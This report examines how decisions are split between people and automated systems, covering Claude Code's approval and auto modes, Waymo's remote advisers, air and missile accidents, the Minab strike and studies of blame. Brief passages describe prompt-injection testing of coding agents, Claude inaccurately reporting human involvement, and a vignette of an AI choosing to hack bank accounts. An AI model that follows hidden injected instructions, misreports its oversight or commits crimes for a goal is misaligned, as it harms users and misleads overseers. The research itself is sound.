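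Evidence from real use also favours the check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

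Even a 13.6% catch rate can be better than no review. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Users reject 3% of requests, so per 1,000 commands they would catch 0.136 dangerous ones and refuse about 30 harmless ones. Ignoring the time it takes, their review is worthwhile if a dangerous command does more than 220 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Losing a company's database is easily that harmful. The automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on Anthropic's internal traffic. At that rate, it would be worthwhile if a dangerous command did only 4.5 times as much harm as a needless refusal. So the case for removing the requests depends on having the automated check to replace them.

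Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The user learns of a blocked action only if Claude cannot find another way to proceed, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

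The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, but does not assess whether the strategy is good. A similar check in the ambulance service might block an order to shut down the crews' radios, but it would allow an order to send every crew over the northern bridge. Auto mode therefore takes over approving the steps, while the user remains responsible for noticing a poor plan.

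### Interrupting instead of approving

Users can also supervise an agent by letting it run and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people move towards this approach as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude's actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%.

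Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but the rate is per turn, and experienced users' turns may involve more work. If their turns contained twice as many actions, 9% would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than before. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each step. The figures also don't show how many errors passed without an interruption.

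The reasons for stopping are more informative. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 turns that Claude ended itself:

| Why users interrupted | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
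| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, over three times as often as it stopped to ask for approval. In these cases, Claude generated the options and the user selected one. On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, so users were relying partly on Claude to recognise when it needed them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

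When other companies' software acted through Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve one by one, so people are less likely to be involved in the tasks where a poor strategy could waste the most work.

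Comparable records from other developers are harder to find. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses a separate dataset but covers the same product, Claude Code. It links how long Claude Code runs between human inputs to productivity measures from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode called Auto-review that resembles auto mode. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test both modes against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. The test compared the products' security, so it doesn't show whether Codex users also reject plans much more often than commands.

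### Waymo's cars ask for advice and can reject it

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. A person can propose a path for the car, but the car's software can reject it. This reverses the usual arrangement, used in Claude Code, where the computer proposes a plan and a person can reject it.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car that meets an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, can send a question to a remote agent. The agent sees the car's camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and might identify the lane that the cones close. In the most complex situations, the agent can suggest a path. The software checks the suggestion against what the car's sensors detect, and may wait before following it, for example until a cyclist has passed.

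In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff influence their vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only make suggestions, which a lorry follows only if it can do so safely. May Mobility's staff can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or suggest another. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

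Waymo told the senator in its letter that its agents answer the software's questions and do not watch the cars. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the software resolves most of its questions before an agent answers. Staff also had a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published the same day, repeats that the software can use or reject the agents' advice.

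It is hard to tell how much the agents matter. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo treats the number of requests as a trade secret and considers it immaterial to how well its software performs. The most useful figure would be how often cars reject advice, the counterpart of the 3% and 39% for Claude Code's users.

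The car's ability to refuse a remote agent's advice does not prevent every error. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car prompted a remote agent to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

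The senator's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The weakness may be inherent in the arrangement. If the car requested help because its software could not determine whether the signals were active, the software had little basis for overruling the answer. Bainbridge described the same problem for people who have to check a computer that has more information than they do.

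### When every car asks at once

A power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some waited in already congested streets.

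SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, though the backlog may not have caused every stall. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. If 1,500 cars each sent one question at the same moment, and 70 agents took 30 seconds over each answer, the last car would wait almost 11 minutes. One agent per 43 cars is enough only while the cars need help at different times.

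Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It is now giving the cars information about power cuts so they can act more decisively. Like Anthropic, Waymo found that a safeguard that was reasonable at a small scale had become a burden, and it let the computer decide more on its own.

Responding to one car's request for help is also different from choosing a strategy for a street. Stanford CIS points out that some of the cars were blocking one another, so clearing a junction could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard to arrange if remote assistance treats each car separately. The company made the strategic decision when it suspended the service, told the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

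Waymo's arrangement also depends on the software detecting when it needs help, since no agent is watching. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to request help. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026. Some had driven into closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. California had already banned the cars from its freeways, and Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

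### Do people lose skill when the computer helps every day?

Some evidence on the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted comes from routine medical practice. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors in Poland performed colonoscopies without AI, before and after they began using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives these details. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before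 (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The researchers did not randomly assign procedures to AI. Once the centres had the software, the patients whom doctors examined without it may have differed from earlier patients, and the season had also changed. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss. A later editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal.

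Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. If the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have been searching less thoroughly rather than becoming less able to recognise an adenoma. Bainbridge's solution of regular practice without the computer might then help less than reminding them that the computer is off.

The practical harm depends on how often doctors work without the software. If they did so in one procedure out of ten and their adenoma detection rate in those procedures fell by 6 percentage points, a rise of about 0.7 points in the other nine would make up for it. The loss would matter much more in a hospital that used the software for half its patients, or if the software failed for a week.

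All of this evidence concerns detection, which is more like noticing that a bridge has closed than deciding how to respond. Doctors look for adenomas in every colonoscopy, whereas a dispatcher may have to replan for a closed bridge only a few times a year. A skill used so rarely might decline more slowly when a computer takes it over, because people lose little practice, or it might already be weak. No comparable study has measured how well professionals choose strategies unaided after months of having a computer choose for them.

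### Where approval has become a formality

In these records, people exercise judgement most clearly when they know something the computer does not. Users of Claude Code interrupt it mainly to supply missing context or corrections, and they send back many of its plans. Even users who can't read the code can compare a plan with what they wanted, but to judge a permission request they have to work out what a line of technical text would do.

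A typical session has about four messages from the user and about 40 actions by Claude. If every action needed permission, the user would have to answer about ten requests for every instruction they wrote, and nearly every answer would be yes. Approval became a formality for most of the paid testers under those conditions, and probably for many ordinary users.

The same could happen with plans. A dispatcher who approves two new strategies a week might examine both, but one who approves a new strategy every two minutes is in much the same position as the testers. A service that wants its dispatchers to make real decisions would do better to let the software handle routine rerouting and show them only the few plans that depend on local knowledge, if it can recognise those plans.

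The 39% rejection rate is also only limited evidence of good judgement, because some users may have rejected sound plans or changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing one. People who ask for a plan may also be unusually willing to read it. The nearest test with professionals is the flight-planning study, in which four out of ten pilots accepted the computer's poor route. Anthropic could run a larger test by adapting its own experiment, replacing the dangerous command with a plausible but flawed plan and having developers work on their own projects.

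## Accident investigations

Accident investigators start from the harm and work backwards, whereas company records give counts of people's decisions. Investigators use flight recorders, radio recordings and interviews to reconstruct who chose what, sometimes second by second.

### Überlingen: two workable plans that conflicted

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

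Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, explains that the computers choose the manoeuvres and the pilots carry them out. When the computers in two aircraft predict a collision, they assign a climb to one and a descent to the other, and announce these manoeuvres about 35 seconds before the closest approach. Each pilot should respond within five seconds.

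| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerted both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev started down just as its TCAS advisory, "climb", sounded. The Boeing's advisory was "descend", and its pilot obeyed |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | The Boeing's advisory changed to a faster descent |
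| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent", but the controller did not hear it |
| 8 | The Tupolev's advisory changed to a faster climb |

The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required distance between the aircraft, but the BFU found that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The TCAS plan would also have worked if the Tupolev had climbed. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended. The controller could not see the TCAS advisories, and the TCAS computers had no record of his instruction. The computers had assigned the descent to the Boeing because it was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev.

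TCAS can swap the two manoeuvres if a crew does the opposite of what it advises. It does this only if the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, because frequent reversals would make pilots trust TCAS less. These two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, so they never met that condition.

The Tupolev's crew noticed that the controller and TCAS contradicted each other. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. They had already started to descend, and the controller's second call seemed to confirm their choice. The BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

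The pilots could not have settled from the rulebooks whether to follow TCAS or the controller. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, described TCAS as an aid and left pilots "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict with another aircraft. It also warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but the warning appeared in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, yet required pilots to follow its advisories. The Tupolev's manual ranked keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision, but also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. European guidance advised pilots to follow TCAS when a controller's instruction contradicted it, but was not legally binding on either airline.

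The crew also had little practice with TCAS. Russia did not require it on domestic flights, the airline had no simulator equipped with it, and neither pilot had ever responded to a real advisory.

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The BFU argued in its final report that pilots have no better basis for the decision than TCAS does. On the night of the collision, the aircraft were approaching each other in the dark at over 360 metres a second, and neither crew could judge the other's path by eye. Code7700, a pilot's website, reports that ICAO now gives TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions. Under this rule, TCAS chooses the manoeuvre in the last half-minute, and pilots may refuse only if following it would be too dangerous.

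The BFU also asked why the controller had acted so late. His colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years, and he was working at two desks while trying to arrange the landing of a delayed Airbus. The visual conflict alert was unavailable, which he did not know. Technicians had also switched off the main telephone system for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe received their own alert about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him. The BFU recommended that Zurich always keep at least two controllers on duty, and that ICAO develop a way to send TCAS advisories automatically to controllers' screens. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

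### Patriot: one minute to overrule the computer

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These roughly match levels 5 and 6 of the 1978 scale. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, and led the Army's human-factors study after the system shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

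The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew checked for a signal from the aircraft's identification equipment, received none and fired, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide.

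The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had followed the rules. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might use. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its own crew did not know about.

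The Patriot crew formally chose whether to fire, but their training favoured firing and they lacked most of the information that would have supported waiting. *American Forces Press Service's Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that US investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official account. Two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles to be launched.

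Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if they make mistakes independently. Suppose each battery has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting a missile that isn't there. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together only once in a million cases, but if the same radio interference affects both, they could both be wrong almost once in 1,000.

Hawley gives a different account of the order to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch, but they left the system in automatic mode. When interference produced a false missile track, the officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18. If this is right, nobody with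 authority over the launch decided to shoot, and the officer made the kind of mode error that Ruff and Calhoun suspected in their experiments with unmanned aircraft. The error was possible because the standby safeguard required an order to make the launchers ready.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and a product of hindsight. Central Command, which ran the war, announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

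### Training for a different battle

Hawley traces both shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which are too fast for a person to control every step of the response. The Army was confident in the system after the war and reduced crews' training and experience. Crews mostly drilled fixed procedures, so they got little practice judging whether the computer was right. A general later asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

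According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". This resembles the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted, but the briefing attributes it to the content of the training, so it isn't clear evidence that using automation made the officers less skilled.

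The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, explained why trusting the computer was dangerous in Iraq. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would then have been wrong about three times in ten.

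The board judged that Patriot had certainly or probably destroyed all nine missiles, and a crew that distrusted the system might have hesitated and let one through. The board recommended more operator oversight and control of major actions, along with better identification equipment and links between air-defence systems.

The BFU wanted pilots to obey their computer, while the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to have more control over theirs. The difference makes sense because the pilots over Überlingen had no useful information that TCAS lacked, and the TCAS plan could fail if only one crew followed it. A Patriot crew with working communications, by contrast, could have learned that friendly aircraft were returning. Waiting a little longer might also have given its computer time to correct itself, whereas waiting over Überlingen used up the time left to avoid a collision.

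After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission. The British recommended checking every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and installing cockpit warnings for every way the equipment can fail. Hawley reports that the Army added checks to firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and similar errors continued in tests of new software. Other air-defence crews have since made the same mistake. In December 2024, the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two returning Navy jets for anti-ship missiles and shot one down, Task & Purpose reports.

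### Tempe: a driver as the last safeguard

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The self-driving system was choosing the car's path and speed. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch for mistakes and take over if necessary.

Uber had left emergencies almost entirely to this driver. According to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, its developers had disabled the self-driving system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking because it was incompatible with the self-driving system.

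The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Smart Cities Dive reports that its programming did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It repeatedly changed its classification of her, and each change reset the tracking, so the system did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around what it treated as a stationary object. It then identified a moving bicycle and abandoned the plan. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and alerted the driver about one second later.

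The car was travelling at 40 miles an hour, or about 18 metres a second. At that speed, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would need about 50 metres to stop. The system first detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 100 metres away, but it didn't alert the driver until the car was less than 4 metres away. An attentive driver might have been able to stop in time, but would have had to see her without the computer's help.

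The driver was not watching the road. In an early interview with the NTSB, the US government's accident investigators, she said that she had been monitoring the system's display and had not used her phones before the crash. Fortune (2019) reports that investigators later found she had been watching a video on a mobile device. She had been driving for only 19 minutes, so fading attention during the trip is a weaker explanation than it would be for someone near the end of a long watch.

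The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* concludes that the crash probably happened because the driver was distracted by her phone and failed to monitor the road and the system. It also faults Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures to prevent complacency. Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

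These findings concern how Uber divided the work between the driver and the computer as much as the driver's conduct. It had automated the ordinary driving, disabled the computer's emergency response and left the rare emergencies to someone with little else to do. Bainbridge had described this arrangement 35 years earlier. A second person might have noticed that the driver was looking down, although the NTSB could not test whether that would have saved Herzberg.

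Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The revision returned part of the emergency response to the computer. The NTSB also asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require safety assessments from companies testing automated vehicles, and NHTSA (2020) quotes this recommendation in its reply.

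Only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Some researchers call this pattern a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, though this driver had also neglected her only task.

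### Minab: what is known about the software

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published the results by 23 October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

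Most public information about the software's role in the strike on an Iranian school comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in the unpublished review. They attributed the strike partly to flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays this account, but its headline goes further than the officials did. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the US military's AI-supported targeting system, had recommended the site as a target, but neither this nor the officials' account is a published official finding.

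It is still unknown whether Maven first identified the site as a target or passed on an entry that people had made earlier. There is also no public information on what the people who approved the strike saw, how long they had, or how often they rejected Maven's other recommendations. Analysts using the same outdated images without AI might have made the same mistake.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't show how much judgement the person exercised, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made the final decision.

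The strike intensified the argument about how much of targeting to automate. A Ukrainian drone developer believed the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. US Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

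Using more AI could help, even after a strike that officials blamed partly on overreliance on AI. Software could compare thousands of targets with recent images and public maps, which a reduced staff might not have time to do. It would help much less if it relied on the same old images as the original recommendation, because it could then repeat the same error. In Skraaning's classification, this would be a systemic failure, not a breakdown of the software.

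### The cases that never became accidents

Accident reports reveal problems that experimenters may never think to test. A laboratory study of operators' attention would probably not have included an order to prepare launchers that also caused them to fire. Most experimenters also would not have given two aircraft crews two workable plans and had each crew follow a different one. The reports also show how staffing, maintenance and training affect a decision long before anyone has to make it.

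Accident investigations can't show how often an allocation of decisions succeeds, because investigators begin with a failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that Patriot computers had misclassified 20 friendly aircraft in 2003 and crews had caught 18 of the errors. Two aircraft would have been lost. The losses would have been the same if the computers had misclassified only two aircraft and crews had caught neither. The investigations into the two shootdowns could read much the same in both cases, even though the crews would have been valuable supervisors only in the first.

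Investigators can sometimes say what would have happened if the decision had been divided differently between people and machines. The BFU's conclusion that the controller's plan would have worked without TCAS is based on recorded flight paths and simple geometry. The British board's view that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado is less certain, because it depends on how the software would have responded to a changed path. Uber was itself under investigation when it made its statement about its revised software, and it already knew what the software had to detect. None of these judgements shows how the alternative would perform in other cases. A Patriot crew that always waited would have spared the Tornado, but might have died if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

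Investigators may also disagree about the cause of a single accident. The US announcement about the Tornado attributed the computer's mistake to the aircraft's failed identification equipment. The British board listed that failure among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's design, rules or operation. A designer who read only the US announcement might repair the aircraft's equipment and leave the Patriot crew's job unchanged. Even the Defense Science Board, which had access to classified briefings, often found too little data to identify the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

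Better records of ordinary operations would fill some of the gaps in accident investigations. An air force could log every classification that a crew questioned, what the crew did next and what the object turned out to be. An ambulance service could do the same with rejected routes, though it would still have to estimate how long those routes would have taken.

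## Who is held responsible, in experiments and in rules

Suppose the routing software sends every crew over the northern bridge, the dispatcher lets the plan go ahead, and a patient dies in an ambulance stuck outside the stadium. Someone who asks whether the dispatcher is responsible could mean several things:

- **Cause.** Would the patient have lived if the dispatcher had acted differently?
- **Blame.** Do the family, the newspapers and the dispatcher's colleagues think the dispatcher did wrong?
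- **Liability.** Does the law make the dispatcher, the ambulance service or the software's supplier pay damages or face punishment?
- **Explanation.** Can the dispatcher say why this plan seemed better than the others?

A person who helps cause a harm may not be the one who is blamed for it, held liable or able to explain it. Patriot crews fired the missiles that killed three airmen in 2003 and nobody faced discipline, while in Tempe prosecutors charged only the safety driver. A dispatcher who clicks "approve" on a plan that leads to a death has helped cause it, but may be unable to explain the plan because the reasons for it are in the software. The ResQu model measures only causal influence, so blame, liability and explanation need separate evidence.

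### The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) argued that software that recommends decisions can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions. A screen keeps users far from the consequences, and a computer that is usually right comes to seem like a legitimate authority. Users may also start to treat the computer as having a will of its own, as pilots do when they ask of an autopilot, "Why did it do that?" They can then attribute the decision to the computer.

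Hospitals use a system called APACHE to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it as one source of advice for doctors. But if its predictions have been good for years and the staff are overworked, its recommendation may become the default. A doctor who turns off life support can then feel that the computer made the decision.

Cummings distinguishes a moral buffer from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people silence their conscience to do something they would normally condemn. A moral buffer is a thing or a process, such as an interface, that makes disengagement easier, even if the doctor isn't looking for an excuse.

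The evidence for moral buffers in 2006 was mostly indirect. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. When that person was out of contact, 35% refused to go on, compared with 70% when the person was in sight and participants had to hold the person's hand on a metal plate. Distance clearly mattered, but no computer was making recommendations. Cummings also cites a study in which 29 computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Neither study measured whether a recommendation makes people feel less responsible for their own choices.

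*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator who had little control can be left with the blame, which protects the reputation of the technical system. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Some researchers have applied it to the Tempe driver.

Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

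Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet managers had known for weeks about the clogging that maintenance workers were trying to fix, and had kept the reactor running. A presidential commission criticised management and the control room's design, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

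Elish accepts that the operators made the accident much worse, but objects that blaming only them overlooks the people who designed the control room and set the maintenance rules. Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it applies, and operators sometimes escape formal blame, as they did in the Patriot shootdowns.

Both problems could affect the same dispatcher. The software's recommendation could make the dispatcher feel less responsible and check less carefully, yet the public could still blame the dispatcher when a patient dies.

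### Whom observers blame when a shared car crashes

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) tested how people assign blame when a person and a machine share control. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to watch and correct mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

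In one story in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the backup driver for the error, whether that driver was a machine or a person. In the tables of an earlier version of the paper, a machine that swerved scored 84 for blame and a person who did the same scored 87.

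In the other story, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup driver did nothing, so both were at fault. These are the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 participants:

| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

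People received more blame than machines for the same failure. But a person who shared the car with a machine got about the same rating as one who shared it with another person. The machine's rating, however, was 11 to 15 points lower when its partner was human. Some of the machine's blame therefore disappeared, whereas the crumple-zone metaphor suggests that it moves to the person. The person would still be worse off if a court had to divide a fixed amount of fault in proportion to these ratings, because a human backup driver would bear 56% of it, compared with half if both drivers were human.

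Awad and Levine found the same pattern in four more studies, including one with mock newspaper articles and one with 2,000 people representative of the US population. The gap was about 17 points in the first two studies, but 11 in the first newspaper study and less than 3 in the representative sample. The general public may therefore blame people only slightly more than machines.

A machine that drives while a person watches is similar to a dispatch system with a sixty-second veto, but the participants rated a backup driver who should have intervened and did not. To test Elish's idea, researchers would have to vary how much time the backup driver had to react and see whether people blame the driver less when there was no realistic chance to act.

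### Blame when an AI agent picks the means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) use a story that is closer to the choice of a strategy. In it, an AI system takes money by hacking into bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated separately, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI were to blame.

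| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |

When the user left the strategy to the AI, participants blamed the user 37 points less. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no further difference. Participants seem to have based their judgment mainly on whether the user had ordered the crime.

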